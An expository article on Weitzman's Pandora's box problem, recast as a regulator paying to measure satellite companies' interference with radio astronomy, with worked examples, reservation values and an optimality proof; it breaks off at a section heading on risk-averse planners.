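# Sequential inspection of candidates whose harm is costly to verify: Pandora's problem and its extensions

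## What does a planner have to decide when harm can be learned only by paying to inspect?

Pandora's problem, from decision theory, is how to choose among options when learning what each is worth costs money. The economist Martin Weitzman posed and solved it in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). Each option is a closed box with a reward inside, and Pandora pays to open boxes one at a time until she stops and keeps the best reward she has found. Economists have since applied the model to job seekers, shoppers and research departments. The same mathematics applies when the concern is harm. Each box then represents someone asking permission to do something both useful and harmful, and opening the box reveals how harmful it is.

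Radio telescopes pick up signals far too weak for commercial networks to detect, so governments reserve certain bands for astronomers and keep other transmitters out. Suppose that several satellite and broadband companies want to use one of these bands, and that the regulator will admit at most one. Each company would earn something from the band but would also interfere with the telescopes, by an amount that differs from company to company and that the regulator can learn only by paying for measurements. Bobbio, Berry and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing with Frictions*, study this conflict with a single company seeking entry, and they point out that similar conflicts arise over water in national parks and over natural habitats. With several companies, the regulator has to decide whose interference to measure first and, after each result, whether to admit a company, measure another or leave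 the band as it is.

### The model

A planner (here the regulator) faces n candidates. Each candidate brings a benefit b and does a harm h. The planner knows b and the probability distribution of h, but not h itself. It can pay an inspection cost k to learn a candidate's harm exactly. The candidate's net value is x = b − h, which can be negative. All of these numbers may differ between candidates.

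The planner inspects one candidate at a time and sees each result before choosing what to do next. It may return to any candidate it inspected earlier. It finally admits one candidate or nobody, and admitting nobody preserves the status quo, which is worth 0. Its payoff is the net value of whomever it admits, minus the cost of every inspection. Weitzman emphasizes that inspection costs add up, while the planner collects only one candidate's value.

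The planner does not know the harms in advance, so it chooses the plan with the highest expected value, which is the average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. For example, a one-in-four chance of gaining 8, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 2. A planner who maximises expected value is risk-neutral, so it finds that gamble as good as a certain 2. This assumption is restrictive when outcomes include harm, because a regulator may want to avoid a ruined telescope more than its probability-weighted loss implies. The regulator then has to include that extra aversion in h.

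A plan consists of a choice of whom to inspect next and a stopping rule. The stopping rule fixes in advance, for every set of results the planner might have, whether to stop or inspect again. It may use only what the planner has already learned, which rules out "stop just before the first bad result."

The model depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the planner must inspect a candidate before admitting it. The second is that the harms are independent, so measuring one company's harm reveals nothing about another's. Independence is doubtful in the radio case, where two companies might well fly nearly identical satellites. Theorists keep the assumption because much of the theory depends on it. *Feasible Search Behavior* (2026), which builds on Weitzman's model, retains it on the ground that Pandora's optimal strategy cannot be derived without it.

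### One candidate

With a single candidate and required inspection the problem has a short solution. After inspecting, the planner admits the candidate if the harm turned out smaller than the benefit, and collects b − h. Otherwise it refuses and collects 0. Either way it receives the larger of b − h and 0, so inspection is worth its price only if

E[max(b − h, 0)] > k,

where E stands for expected value. If the two sides are equal, the planner can do either.

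Suppose a company brings a benefit of 10 and its interference does a harm of 4 or 18, with equal probability. The average harm is 11, which is more than the benefit, so without a measurement the planner should refuse the company. With a measurement, the planner can accept the company if the harm is 4, for a net value of 6, and refuse it if the harm is 18, for a net value of 0. The average gain before the measurement fee is therefore 3. If the fee is 2, commissioning the measurement is worth 1 on average, but if the fee is 4, the planner does better to refuse the company without measuring.

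The calculation does not change if the bad outcome is a harm of 1,800 instead of 18, because a planner who discovers the harm does not suffer it. This holds only because inspection is exact and comes before admission, so it would be rash to apply the conclusion to a measurement that can miss an interfering signal.

The fee is also irrelevant once the planner has paid it. A planner who spent 2 and found a net value of 1 should admit the candidate, because refusing would increase the total loss from 1 to 2. Requiring inspection wastes the fee when no result could change the decision. If the harm could only be 4 or 8, the company would be worth admitting either way, but the planner would still have to pay for the measurement. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) drops the requirement, with large consequences.

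The same test works when the planner has a fallback better than the status quo. If the fallback is worth y, an inspection helps only by the amount, if any, by which x exceeds y, so the condition becomes E[max(x − y, 0)] > k. With a fallback worth 3, inspecting the company in the example gains 3 half the time, or 1.5 on average, so a measurement costing 2 is no longer worth it.

### What a second candidate adds

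When two candidates are left to inspect, the test above is no longer enough, because the planner can follow a disappointing first inspection with a second. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025), a tutorial on such problems, works through a small example that is easy to restate in terms of harms.

The regulator has already measured company C and found a net value of 10. The remaining companies, A and B, would each bring a benefit of 20 and cost 1 to measure. A's harm is 6 or 20 with equal probability, so its net value is 14 or 0. B's harm is 2 with probability 1/5 and otherwise 20, so its net value is 18 or 0. The money already spent measuring C does not enter the comparison.

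| Plan | Expected value of the company admitted | Expected cost of measurements | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop now and admit C | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Measure A, then stop | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| Measure B, then stop | 11.6 | 1 | 10.6 |
| Measure A; if A is bad, measure B | 12.8 | 1.5 | 11.3 |
| Measure B; if B is bad, measure A | 13.2 | 1.8 | 11.4 |
| Measure both regardless | 13.2 | 2 | 11.2 |

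If the regulator could make only one more measurement, it should measure A. If it may continue after a bad result, it should start with B, a plan that Scully and Terenin note is the best of all. The middle columns show why. A regulator who starts with A stops at 14 half the time and never finds out whether B would have given 18. Starting with B raises the expected value of the company admitted by 0.4, but adds 0.3 in cost because it requires more measurements on average. The net gain is small here, but in other instances, always making the inspection that would look best if it were the last falls short of the optimum by an arbitrarily large amount.

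The stopping decision changes too. Suppose the regulator has measured A and found a net value of 14. B has a 1/5 chance of beating that by 4, so measuring it would add 0.8 on average. Measuring B costs 1, so the regulator should stop. If it cost 0.5, the regulator should continue. Whether to accept a find therefore depends not only on its net value but also on which candidates remain uninspected and what inspecting them would cost.

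### How fast the plans multiply

In the example, one can list the sensible plans and compare them, but this quickly becomes impractical as the number of candidates grows. There are n factorial orders in which to inspect n candidates, which is 2 for two candidates, 24 for four, and 3,628,800 for ten. There are even more plans than orders, because the planner can choose what to inspect next based on earlier results, such as D after a good result from A and E after a bad one, and can stop at any point.

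Suppose each candidate's harm has just two possible levels, which keeps the number of plans as low as possible. Let P(n) be the number of plans available with n candidates uninspected. Stopping at once counts as one plan. Otherwise, the planner inspects any one of the n candidates and has a plan for the remaining n − 1 for each harm level it might find. The two plans can be the same or different, so P(n) = 1 + n × P(n − 1)², with P(0) = 1. That gives 2 plans for one candidate, 9 for two, 244 for three, 238,145 for four and about 284 billion for five. For ten candidates, the number of plans has more than 390 digits.

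Many of these plans are foolish, and there is a standard way to avoid going through them. It is called dynamic programming, and it consists in solving the last decision first and working backwards. Let S be the set of candidates not yet inspected and y the best value in hand, counting the status quo. Leaving aside the delays and discounting that Weitzman also allows for, the value V of carrying on optimally from that position satisfies

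V(S, y) = max{ y, max over i in S of ( −kᵢ + E[V(S without i, max(y, xᵢ))] ) },

and V = y when no one is left to inspect. The planner either stops and takes y, or pays to inspect the most promising candidate i and continues from the new position, with y replaced by xᵢ if that is higher. The single number y is enough to summarise all past inspections because the planner can go back to its best find and because, under independence, the other results have no bearing on what remains.

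This greatly reduces the work. Ten candidates have only 1,024 subsets, which a computer can handle easily. But the number of subsets doubles with each additional candidate and passes a trillion at forty, and for each subset the planner needs V at every value of y that could arise. Weitzman expected the computation to be "a combinatoric task of unwieldy proportions" unless there were very few boxes. The result would also be a long list of instructions, one per situation, from which it would be hard to learn why B comes before A. Beyhaghi and Cai observe in their survey of the field, *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), that it is not clear at first sight that the best plan has a description of manageable length, but Weitzman proved that it is enough to rank the candidates by one number each, computed separately.

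### Two meanings of "single-agent"

Papers on costly inspection often describe a problem as "single-agent", but they don't all mean the same thing by it. Doval uses the term for Weitzman's problem, in which one person makes all the decisions, however many boxes there are. Chen, Hu and Yang (2022), in *Information Design in Allocation with Costly Verification*, use it for a problem with one candidate. In their model, a principal decides whether to give an object to an agent who always wants it. The agent has private information about how much the principal would gain by giving it away, and the principal can check the agent's claims at a cost. They treat the case of several agents as a separate extension.

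So a regulator that uses its own instruments to measure interference from forty companies has a single-agent problem in Doval's sense. Chen and colleagues' sense of the term instead covers a regulator deciding whether to believe one company's report about itself, even though both the regulator and the company make choices.

The model set out above is single-agent in Doval's sense because its candidates, though many, are all passive. A passive candidate's harm has the same distribution whatever the planner does. People, however, respond to the planner's procedure, and their responses can turn a good order of inspection into a bad one. *Descending Price Optimally Coordinates Search* (Kleinberg, Waggoner and Weyl, 2016) studies auctions where bidders must pay to learn what the item is worth to them. It separates inspection from competition by first solving each bidder's own inspection problem,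 which is easy, and only then letting the bidders compete. In some of its examples, a standard auction format eliminates all the gains from trade because bidders must decide whether to investigate before they know what price they would pay. *Competitive Information Design for Pandora's Box* (2021) goes further and adds a party for each box who chooses what inspecting it will reveal.

The radio-astronomy study by Bobbio and colleagues has one entrant, a company that knows its own benefit, and astronomers who know the harm and may exaggerate it. The regulator uses inspections and an entry fee to get both to report truthfully. According to the paper, the analysis extends readily to several companies if all of them would do the same harm, because there is still only one harm to verify. If the harm depends on which company enters, the planner might have to inspect the companies in sequence. Bobbio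 and colleagues call this "a Pandora-like search" with added complexities and say such problems are generally harder to solve.

They make the remark in a list of directions for future work and do not prove it. It seems right, but the number of companies cannot be the only difficulty, since Weitzman's problem has many boxes and an exact solution that is easy to compute. Weitzman's model leaves out an incumbent who could misstate a different harm for each company, companies that could misstate their benefits, and the requirement that entry fees cover the inspections.

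## What is the best order of inspection when the candidates are independent?

The planner should inspect candidates in descending order of reservation value and stop once the best value it has found exceeds the reservation value of every uninspected candidate. Weitzman proved that no other plan does better. Each candidate's reservation value depends only on its own inspection cost and probability distribution, so a planner with forty candidates can solve forty short equations instead of working through a trillion sets of candidates.

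### The full model

Weitzman's boxes have a feature that the candidates described so far lack: their contents take time to learn. Opening box i costs kᵢ at once, but Pandora sees the reward xᵢ only after a delay tᵢ. She discounts the future at an interest rate r, so a payoff that arrives after the delay is worth only a fraction βᵢ = e^(−r·tᵢ) of the same payoff today. She also holds a fallback reward from the start, which can stand for the status quo. With these delays, the recursive equation of the previous section becomes

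V(S, y) = max{ y, max over i in S of ( −kᵢ + βᵢ E[V(S without i, max(y, xᵢ))] ) },

with V = y when no closed boxes remain.

The factor β can also account for the danger of inspection itself. Weitzman notes that 1 − β can represent the chance that an inspection causes a catastrophic accident, which wipes out all the rewards and ends the search.

Solving this equation directly is as unwieldy as it was without delays, so Weitzman looked for a way to value each box separately.

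### The reservation value

Leaving delays aside, the test for a single candidate with a fallback already shows when an inspection is worth its fee. If the fallback is very high, inspecting wastes the fee, and if it is very low, inspecting is the better choice. In between lies a sure payoff z at which the planner is indifferent between taking it at once and first inspecting the candidate:

k = E[max(x − z, 0)].

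The solution z is the candidate's reservation value. The right-hand side is the average amount by which x exceeds z, counting zero when it doesn't. This average falls steadily towards 0 as z rises and grows without limit as z falls, so the equation has exactly one solution for any positive inspection cost. A computer can find it by trying a value and adjusting it up or down. With delays, the equation becomes k = β E[max(x − z, 0)] − (1 − β)z, where the last term is the loss from waiting for z.

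Weitzman also interprets a candidate's reservation value as what the planner would earn, net of inspection costs, from the best possible search through an endless supply of identical candidates with independent results.

This is easiest to see for a candidate that can only succeed or fail. Suppose that its net value is R with probability p and 0 otherwise. For a positive z, the equation becomes k = p(R − z), so

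z = R − k/p.

With an endless supply of such candidates, the planner would need 1/p inspections on average to find a success, spending k/p to collect R. In the example with three satellite companies, A had an even chance of a net value of 14, and B had a one-in-five chance of 18. Each cost 1 to measure. A's reservation value is therefore 14 − 2 = 12 and B's is 18 − 5 = 13, so the regulator should start with B, as the comparison of all six plans also showed.

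Weitzman states the formula for candidates whose expected net gain, pR − k, is positive. Writing it as (pR − k)/p shows that when two candidates have the same expected net gain, the planner should first inspect the one less likely to succeed. If all successes are worth the same R, the planner should start with the candidate that has the highest probability of success per unit of cost, which was already a well-known rule for finding a lost object.

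The accident interpretation of β gives a simple formula in what Weitzman calls the gold-mining problem. Mine i contains an amount Gᵢ of gold, and the only digging machine breaks down for good with probability qᵢ after extracting it. The reservation value is Gᵢ/qᵢ, so the owner should start with the mine that has the most gold per unit of breakdown risk. Weitzman describes this as an almost degenerate case of Pandora's problem, since the owner learns nothing from digging.

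### The rule

Weitzman's rule has two parts, one for choosing whom to inspect and one for stopping.

- Selection rule: if the planner inspects anyone, it should inspect the remaining candidate with the highest reservation value.
- Stopping rule: the planner should stop as soon as its best find exceeds the reservation value of every remaining candidate. It then admits that best find.

The status quo counts as a find worth 0, so the searcher in *Algorithmic Information Design for Searchers with Uncertain Alternatives* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2026) discards every box with a negative reservation value before starting.

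In the satellite example, the regulator already has company C, with a net value of 10. B's reservation value of 13 is higher, so the regulator measures B. If B is worth 18, the regulator stops, because 18 exceeds A's reservation value of 12. If B is worth 0, the best find is still C at 10, so the regulator measures A next.

The results of inspections never change the order, so the planner can write down the whole list before the first inspection. The results determine only how far down the list it gets. The list runs from the highest reservation value to the lowest, while the planner's best find can only improve as it inspects more candidates. It stops when its best find is at least as high as the next candidate's reservation value.

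### Alpha and omega

In Weitzman's main example, a research department wants a cheaper way to make a product. It is considering two technologies, alpha and omega, and would use at most one of them even if it developed both. The interest rate is 10 per cent per period.

| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of development | 15 | 20 |
| Time until the result | 1 period | 2 periods |
| Saving | 100 or 55, equally likely | 240 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0 |
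| Average saving, before discounting | 77.5 | 48 |
| Expected value if developed alone | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Reservation value | 55.8 | 58.0 |

Omega should be developed first because it has the higher reservation value, and working through the alternatives confirms this. Weitzman guessed that most economists or engineers would start with alpha, which is cheaper and quicker to develop and whose payoff has a higher average, a higher minimum and less variance.

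Suppose the department starts with alpha. If the saving is 100, developing omega as well would be worth −20 + (0.2 × 240 + 0.8 × 100)/1.1² = 85.8, which is less than 100, so the department stops. If the saving is 55, the same calculation gives 56.0, slightly more than 55, so it continues. Weighting the two cases equally, discounting by one period and subtracting alpha's cost gives starting with alpha an expected value of 55.9.

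Now suppose it starts with omega. If omega succeeds, the department has 240 and stops. If omega fails, it develops alpha, which is worth 55.5 at that point. The plan is worth −20 + (0.2 × 240 + 0.8 × 55.5)/1.1² = 56.3.

The reason is clearer when Beyhaghi and Cai rework the example without the delays, which gives reservation values of 70 for alpha and 140 for omega. A department that starts with alpha then develops omega whatever it finds, because 140 exceeds both of alpha's possible payoffs, 55 and 100. It therefore always pays the full 35. A department that starts with omega can skip alpha if omega succeeds. Both plans end with the same technology in use, so they differ only in the fifth of cases in which the second department saves alpha's cost of 15. That saving is worth 3 on average, so starting with omega yields 78 and starting with alpha yields 75.

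Alpha is still the more valuable project. Without it, the department's best expected net payoff would fall from 78 to 28, whereas without omega it would fall only to 62.5. The department also ends up using alpha four times out of five. Weitzman's point is that the more valuable project need not be inspected first. A long shot belongs early in the search because its rare success makes the other inspections unnecessary.

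### Why the index looks only one inspection ahead

The equation for z compares the sure payoff with inspecting the candidate and then stopping, although a real planner may go on to inspect others. Weitzman thought it remarkable that such a short-sighted comparison was enough to determine the best order.

The planner can decide whether to continue by considering only one more inspection. Let j be the remaining candidate with the highest reservation value, and suppose the best find so far exactly equals that value. The other remaining candidates have lower reservation values, so none of them is worth inspecting. Inspecting j cannot make the best find worse, so the planner would stop after j whatever the result. Continuing therefore means inspecting j and then stopping.

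If the best find so far is below j's reservation value, inspecting j and then stopping is better than stopping now. The option to continue after j can only add to that advantage, so the planner can decide whether to stop without looking further ahead. Showing that j should also go first takes a further argument, which is given in the proof below.

A planner can easily confuse the reservation value with a cruder index, the amount that inspecting a candidate would add to the current best find. Scully and Terenin call the policy of always inspecting the candidate that would add most "one-step lookahead". In the satellite example, this policy starts with A. The reservation value is instead how good the best find would have to be before the candidate was no longer worth inspecting. As the best find rises from 10, the amount A would add shrinks faster than the amount B would add, because A's gain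 comes half the time and B's only a fifth of the time. At 12, inspecting A adds nothing, while inspecting B still adds 0.2.

Outcomes below z do not affect the order, because they contribute zero to E[max(x − z, 0)]. In the version without delays, alpha's reservation value is 70 whether its worse outcome is 55, 0 or 69. Weitzman explains that the planner could inspect a candidate at any time, so the only reason to do it now is the chance of a result good enough to end the search. For a planner worried about harm, this means that the severity of a candidate's worst case does not affect its place in the order.

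Poor outcomes still affect what the planner earns. If alpha's worse outcome were 69 instead of 55, the department would still start with omega, but it would gain an extra 14 whenever omega failed and alpha produced its worse outcome. That happens 40 per cent of the time, so the best plan would be worth 83.6 instead of 78.

### Why no plan can do better

Weitzman proved the rule by induction. He assumed it was right for some number of closed boxes, added one more, and supposed that Pandora did best to begin with a box other than the one with the highest reservation value. About two pages of algebra then show that she would gain by opening the box with the highest value first. The argument covers delays but gives little sense of why the rule works. Kleinberg and colleagues found a shorter proof for the case without delays, which also gives the exact amount Pandora earns by following the rule.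 Singla (2022), in *Pandora's Box and Index Policies*, explains the proof with an imaginary investor, and the version here follows that idea.

The reservation value z divides each candidate's net value x into a capped value, c = min(x, z), and a surplus above z, s = max(x − z, 0), so x = c + s. By the definition of z, the average surplus is k.

Suppose an investor offers the planner a deal on every candidate. Whenever the planner inspects a candidate, the investor pays the fee k, and the planner owes the investor that candidate's surplus whether or not the planner admits the candidate. The surplus averages k, so the deal leaves the planner's expected payoff unchanged.

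The planner chooses whom to inspect, but it cannot use that choice to cheat the investor. It must decide whether to inspect a candidate before it sees the candidate's net value, and the results from other candidates give it no information about that value. The surplus therefore still averages k over the occasions when the planner inspects the candidate.

Under the deal, the planner pays no fees. If it admits a candidate, it collects x, hands over s and keeps the capped value c. If it inspects a candidate and then passes it over, it gets nothing from it and still owes the surplus, if there is one. Let I equal 1 for each candidate that the planner inspects and A equal 1 for the one it admits, with both 0 otherwise. Then, for any plan whatever,

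expected payoff = E[ sum over candidates of ( A·c − (I − A)·s ) ].

The planner never admits a candidate without inspecting it, so I − A is never negative and the second term cannot increase the payoff. The planner admits at most one candidate, so the first term cannot exceed the highest capped value, or 0 if every capped value is negative. Therefore, no plan can have an expected payoff above the expected highest capped value, counting the status quo as 0.

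We still have to show that a planner who follows Weitzman's rule earns exactly this much. The planner could earn less only by passing over a candidate with a surplus or by admitting a candidate whose capped value is not the highest.

A planner who follows the rule never owes a surplus on a candidate it passed over, because it admits any candidate whose net value turns out to exceed its reservation value. When the planner finds such a candidate, the stopping rule ends the search, since every uninspected candidate has a reservation value no higher than this one's. The new candidate is also the best found so far, since the planner would have stopped earlier if a previous candidate had been worth more than this one's reservation value.

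If the admitted candidate's net value is no higher than its reservation value, its capped value equals its net value. No candidate's capped value exceeds its own net value or its own reservation value. The other inspected candidates have net values no higher than the admitted candidate's, and the uninspected ones have reservation values below it, because the planner stopped. So no other candidate has a higher capped value.

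If the admitted candidate's net value is above its reservation value, its capped value equals its reservation value, and it was the last candidate the planner inspected. The earlier candidates turned out to be worth no more than that reservation value, and the later ones have reservation values no higher than it, so again no candidate has a higher capped value. If the planner admits no one, every capped value is 0 or less, and the status quo was the best available option.

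The rule therefore earns as much as any plan could. In the alpha and omega example without delays, alpha's capped value is 55 or 70 and omega's is 0 or 140. The expected highest capped value is 0.2 × 140 + 0.8 × 62.5 = 78, and Beyhaghi and Cai point out that the rule yields exactly this amount. A department that starts with alpha develops omega too, and one time in ten it finds savings of both 100 and 240. It then passes over alpha and forgoes a surplus of 30, so it loses 3 on average, the same as the shortfall calculated earlier.

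The same accounting reproduces all six payoffs in the satellite example. A's capped value is 12 or 0, B's is 13 or 0, and C counts at its full 10 because the regulator has already paid for its measurement.

| Plan | Expected capped value of the company admitted | Expected surplus passed over | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop now and admit C | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Measure A, then stop | 11 | 0 | 11 |
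| Measure B, then stop | 10.6 | 0 | 10.6 |
| Measure A; if A is bad, measure B | 11.3 | 0 | 11.3 |
| Measure B; if B is bad, measure A | 11.4 | 0 | 11.4 |
| Measure both regardless | 11.4 | 0.2 | 11.2 |

A regulator who inspects A first and stops at a good result sometimes admits A, with a capped value of 12, when B's capped value would have been 13. A regulator who measures both companies whatever the first result always admits the one with the higher capped value, but sometimes rejects A after finding it worth 14, which is 2 above its reservation value.

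Kleinberg and colleagues present the deal as a financial contract. The planner sells an option to buy the item at a fixed "strike price", the reservation value, and uses the proceeds to pay for the inspection. They call the capped value the "covered call value", after traders' name for such a position, and use it to show that an auction with a falling price coordinates the bidders' inspections. According to Beyhaghi and Cai, other economists reached the same reduction independently.

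Capped values also make it easy to predict which candidate wins. Du and colleagues use them to summarise a seller's rivals in one number, the highest capped value among them. The buyer takes the seller's product if the product's capped value is higher than that number and not negative. A candidate's low outcomes therefore also affect its chance of admission, even though they don't affect its place in the inspection order.

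### The link to bandit problems

Weitzman's rule is a special case of John Gittins's result for multi-armed bandit problems. In these problems, a gambler faces several slot machines and can play one at a time. Each play brings a payoff and may change what the gambler knows about that machine, but leaves the other machines unchanged. Gittins showed that the gambler can compute an index for each machine from that machine's state alone, and should always play the machine with the highest index. Researchers had thought the problem so hard that, in an anecdote retold by Scully and Terenin, one eminent colleague denied that anyone could solve it.

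The Gittins index comes from the same comparison as the reservation value. It is the sure payoff at which the gambler is indifferent between taking it now and continuing with this one machine while keeping the right to take it later. In general, continuing may involve many plays, so computing the index requires solving a stopping problem. Pandora's boxes are much simpler because opening a box reveals everything about it in one step. *Schedules and Prioritization* (Chen and Urgun, 2026) derives the reservation value from a general index by imposing this one-step restriction.

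Once the planner has inspected a candidate, that candidate's index is its net value, so the selection and stopping rules combine into one. The planner finds the candidate with the highest index, inspects it if it hasn't been inspected, and admits it if it has.

The capped value has a general counterpart too. Scully and Terenin define it as the lowest index that a machine passes through before it finishes. A candidate has only two indices, z before inspection and x afterwards, and the lower of them is its capped value. The idea goes back to *On the Gittins Index for Multiarmed Bandits* (1992), where Weber proved the general theorem without comparing plans in which two machines swap places. Weber also showed that an extra machine is worth less the more machines are already available. For Pandora's problem, this follows from the formula for what the rule earns, since another capped value raises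 the maximum by less when there are already more of them.

### What the proof depends on

The proof uses five assumptions, and each of them supports a particular step.

- The harms are independent. If one company's result gave a hint about another's, the planner could wait for a favourable hint before inspecting the second company. Its surplus would then average more than k on the occasions when the planner inspected it. The investor's deal would no longer be fair, and the planner could earn more without it than the proof allows.
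- The planner admits at most one candidate. Without this, the highest capped value would not limit the payoff. Scully and Terenin show that the rule still works if the planner selects a fixed number of candidates and their values simply add up, with the sum of the highest capped values taking the place of the maximum. Harms that interact do not add up in this way.
- Inspection is required. A planner who admits a candidate unverified collects its whole net value, surplus included, without paying k. It can therefore do better than the highest capped value.
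- The planner can return to earlier candidates at no cost. The upper limit holds without this, but the planner may be unable to reach it, because the rule sometimes tells it to go back.
- The candidates are passive. The planner computes reservation values from distributions and costs that it takes as fixed. If companies change their equipment or hide information in response to the order of inspection, those numbers no longer describe them.

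Suppose the planner loses free return and must accept or refuse each candidate on the spot, in an order someone else has chosen. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a single threshold still guarantees half of what the best plan with free return would achieve. The planner sets the threshold at the median of the highest capped value, skips anyone with a lower reservation value, and admits the first inspected candidate whose net value reaches the threshold. This planner never passes over a surplus either, so the same accounting applies.

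Weitzman warned that the rule "does not readily generalize" and that it depends on the simplifying assumptions more than one might suppose. His simplest example is a limit on the number of inspections. A department that could develop only one technology should choose alpha, even though omega has the higher reservation value. If the planner can inspect several candidates but not all of them, it must first choose which group to consider, which may require comparing many combinations. The rule then gives the right order within that group.

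The rule can also fail if the planner collects benefits from a candidate during the search. Suppose a regulator could let a company operate provisionally while it makes later measurements. The regulator might then do best to start with a safe company that is cheap to inspect, even if it doesn't expect to keep that company, just for the benefits of its operation in the meantime.

An index rule remains optimal under some departures from the basic model. If inspection costs are random but unrelated to anything else, the planner can use their averages. Chen and Urgun show that an index rule also remains optimal for certain planners who distrust their own probabilities. For example, a planner might judge each candidate by the least favourable of several plausible distributions, provided that its doubts about one candidate are separate from its doubts about the others. This is useful for harms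 that have rarely been measured, because the planner need not settle on a single distribution for each candidate.

Weitzman thought that simultaneous inspections would be very hard to model well, though he suspected, perhaps wishfully, that something like his rule would still be part of the answer. *Batched Pandora's Box* (2026) examines a version in which the searcher opens boxes in batches and sees the results of one batch before choosing the next. If the same box can appear in more than one batch, the solution still has an index structure like Weitzman's. If each box can appear only once, finding the exact optimum is NP-hard for any fixed batch size of three or more, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. In that version, the searcher can also do better by choosing later batches based on earlier results than by following a list drawn up in advance.

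## How do differences between the candidates change who is inspected first and when inspection stops?

A candidate moves up the inspection order when its benefit rises, its inspection cost falls, or its harm becomes more likely to be low. We can study these effects separately by splitting the reservation value into a benefit part and a harm part.

### The harm threshold

The reservation value z solves k = E[max(x − z, 0)], where the net value x is b − h. Substituting for x gives k = E[max((b − z) − h, 0)], in which b and z appear only as the difference b − z. Call this difference the harm threshold, t. Then

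k = E[max(t − h, 0)] and z = b − t.

The first equation does not contain b, so the planner can calculate t from the inspection cost and the distribution of harm alone. An extra unit of benefit then raises z by one unit.

A candidate is worth inspecting on its own if E[max(b − h, 0)] > k, which holds exactly when its benefit b is greater than the threshold t. The same threshold applies to the harm found by inspection. If the harm is below t, the candidate's net value is above its reservation value, so a planner following Weitzman's rule admits it at once. If the harm is above t, the search may continue.

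Economists call a harm whose size depends on who causes it an identity-dependent externality. Weitzman's rule remains optimal when harms differ in this way, because its proof allows each candidate to have its own distribution of net values. The planner can include in b anything else it knows about a candidate, such as a licence fee or a nuisance of known size. The rule may fail only if the harm one candidate does depends on who else is admitted. A later section covers this case.

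If all the benefits are equal and the planner has to admit somebody, b doesn't affect the order of inspection or when it stops. The planner inspects candidates in ascending order of t and stops when the lowest harm it has found is below the next threshold. This is the loss-minimising form of Pandora's problem, which Beyhaghi and Cai describe as equivalent to the usual one when the aim is an exact optimum.

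### Three candidates

Suppose three new companies, again called A, B and C, apply for the protected band, and the regulator must inspect a company before admitting it. Each company's harm is 0 with probability p and 20 otherwise. Only a harm of 0 falls below the threshold t, so the equation for t becomes k = pt, which gives t = k/p.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit b | 10 | 12 | 7 |
| Probability of no harm p | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
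| Inspection cost k | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Harm threshold t | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Reservation value z | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Expected payoff if it were the only candidate | 6.4 | 4.5 | 5.4 |

The regulator should inspect B first, then A, then C, even though B is worth the least on its own and is the most likely to be harmful.

At the start, the regulator's best option is the status quo, worth 0. B's reservation value of 9 is higher, so the regulator pays 1.5 to inspect B. If B is harmless, its net value of 12 exceeds A's reservation value of 8, and the regulator stops. If B's harm is 20, its net value is −8, so the regulator refuses it and the status quo is still the best option. The regulator then pays 1.6 to inspect A. If A is harmless, its net value of 10 exceeds C's reservation value of 6, and the regulator stops. If A is harmful too, the regulator pays 0.9 to inspect C.

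| Result of the inspections | Probability | Decision | Payoff after inspection costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| B harmless | 0.5 | Admit B | 10.5 |
| B harmful, A harmless | 0.4 | Admit A | 6.9 |
| B and A harmful, C harmless | 0.09 | Admit C | 3 |
| All three harmful | 0.01 | Admit nobody | −4 |

The average payoff is 8.24, which equals the expected highest capped value, 0.5 × 9 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.09 × 6.

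A regulator that starts with A finds it harmless 80 per cent of the time. It should then stop, because A's value of 10 exceeds B's reservation value of 9. Inspecting B would improve the result by 2 half the time, an average gain of 1, which is less than the inspection cost of 1.5. If A is harmful, the regulator goes on to B and then C. This plan yields 7.84 on average. Compared with the best plan, it saves an average of 0.4 in inspection costs, but the company admitted is worth 0.8 less on average.

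Starting with C is worse still and yields at most 7.43. Even a harmless C is worth only 7, less than the reservation values of both A and B, so the regulator would go on to inspect B whatever it found in C. Inspecting C first therefore rarely saves it anything.

### What moves a candidate forward or back

A's reservation value is one unit below B's, so the regulator would inspect A first if A's benefit rose above 11. Changes in inspection cost have a larger effect. E[max(t − h, 0)] rises with t at a rate equal to the probability that the harm is below t, so an extra unit of inspection cost lowers a candidate's reservation value by 1 divided by that probability. The reduction is 2 for B and about 1.1 for C. Higher costs lower the reservation value most for candidates with a low chance of a good result, because the planner must on average carry out more inspections to find one. If B's inspection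 cost rose from 1.5 to above 2, the regulator should start with A.

Higher inspection costs can also end the search earlier, because they lower the reservation values that the planner's best option so far must exceed for the search to stop. If inspecting C cost more than 6.3, its reservation value would be negative, and the regulator would stop after finding A and B harmful and leave the band as it is.

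A candidate is inspected earlier when its harm is more uncertain, provided that its average harm stays the same. In the table below, A's benefit stays at 10, its inspection cost at 1.6 and its average harm at 4, while its possible harms spread further apart.

| A's harm | Threshold t | Reservation value z | Expected payoff if A were the only candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 for certain | 5.6 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
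| 2 or 6, equally likely | 5.2 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| 0 or 8, equally likely | 3.2 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| 0 with probability 0.8, otherwise 20 | 2 | 8 | 6.4 |
| 0 with probability 0.9, otherwise 40 | 1.8 | 8.2 | 7.4 |

In the first three rows, the regulator would admit A whatever it found, so A's value on its own is the same in all three. But the regulator inspects A after C, whose reservation value is 6, in the first two rows and before C in the third. A moves ahead in the third row because inspecting it has a one-half chance of revealing no harm and ending the search. Weitzman states the general result that spreading out a distribution without changing its average raises the reservation value.

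This result does not apply when a regulator learns only that a company's interference could be worse than it had thought. In the table, each worse bad outcome comes with better chances of a good one. Without those better chances, the average harm rises too, and the company either keeps its place in the order or moves back.

Making a candidate's bad outcome worse doesn't change its place in the inspection order if that outcome was already above the candidate's threshold t. A's threshold stays at 2 whether its bad outcome is a harm of 3, 20 or 20,000. The size of that harm can still affect when the regulator stops. Suppose B has turned out harmful. If A then shows a harm of 3, it is worth 7, which is more than C's reservation value of 6, so the regulator admits A. If the harm is 5, A is worth only 5, so the regulator inspects C and keeps A as a fallback. If the harm is 20, the regulator refuses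 A.

### A planner who dislikes risk

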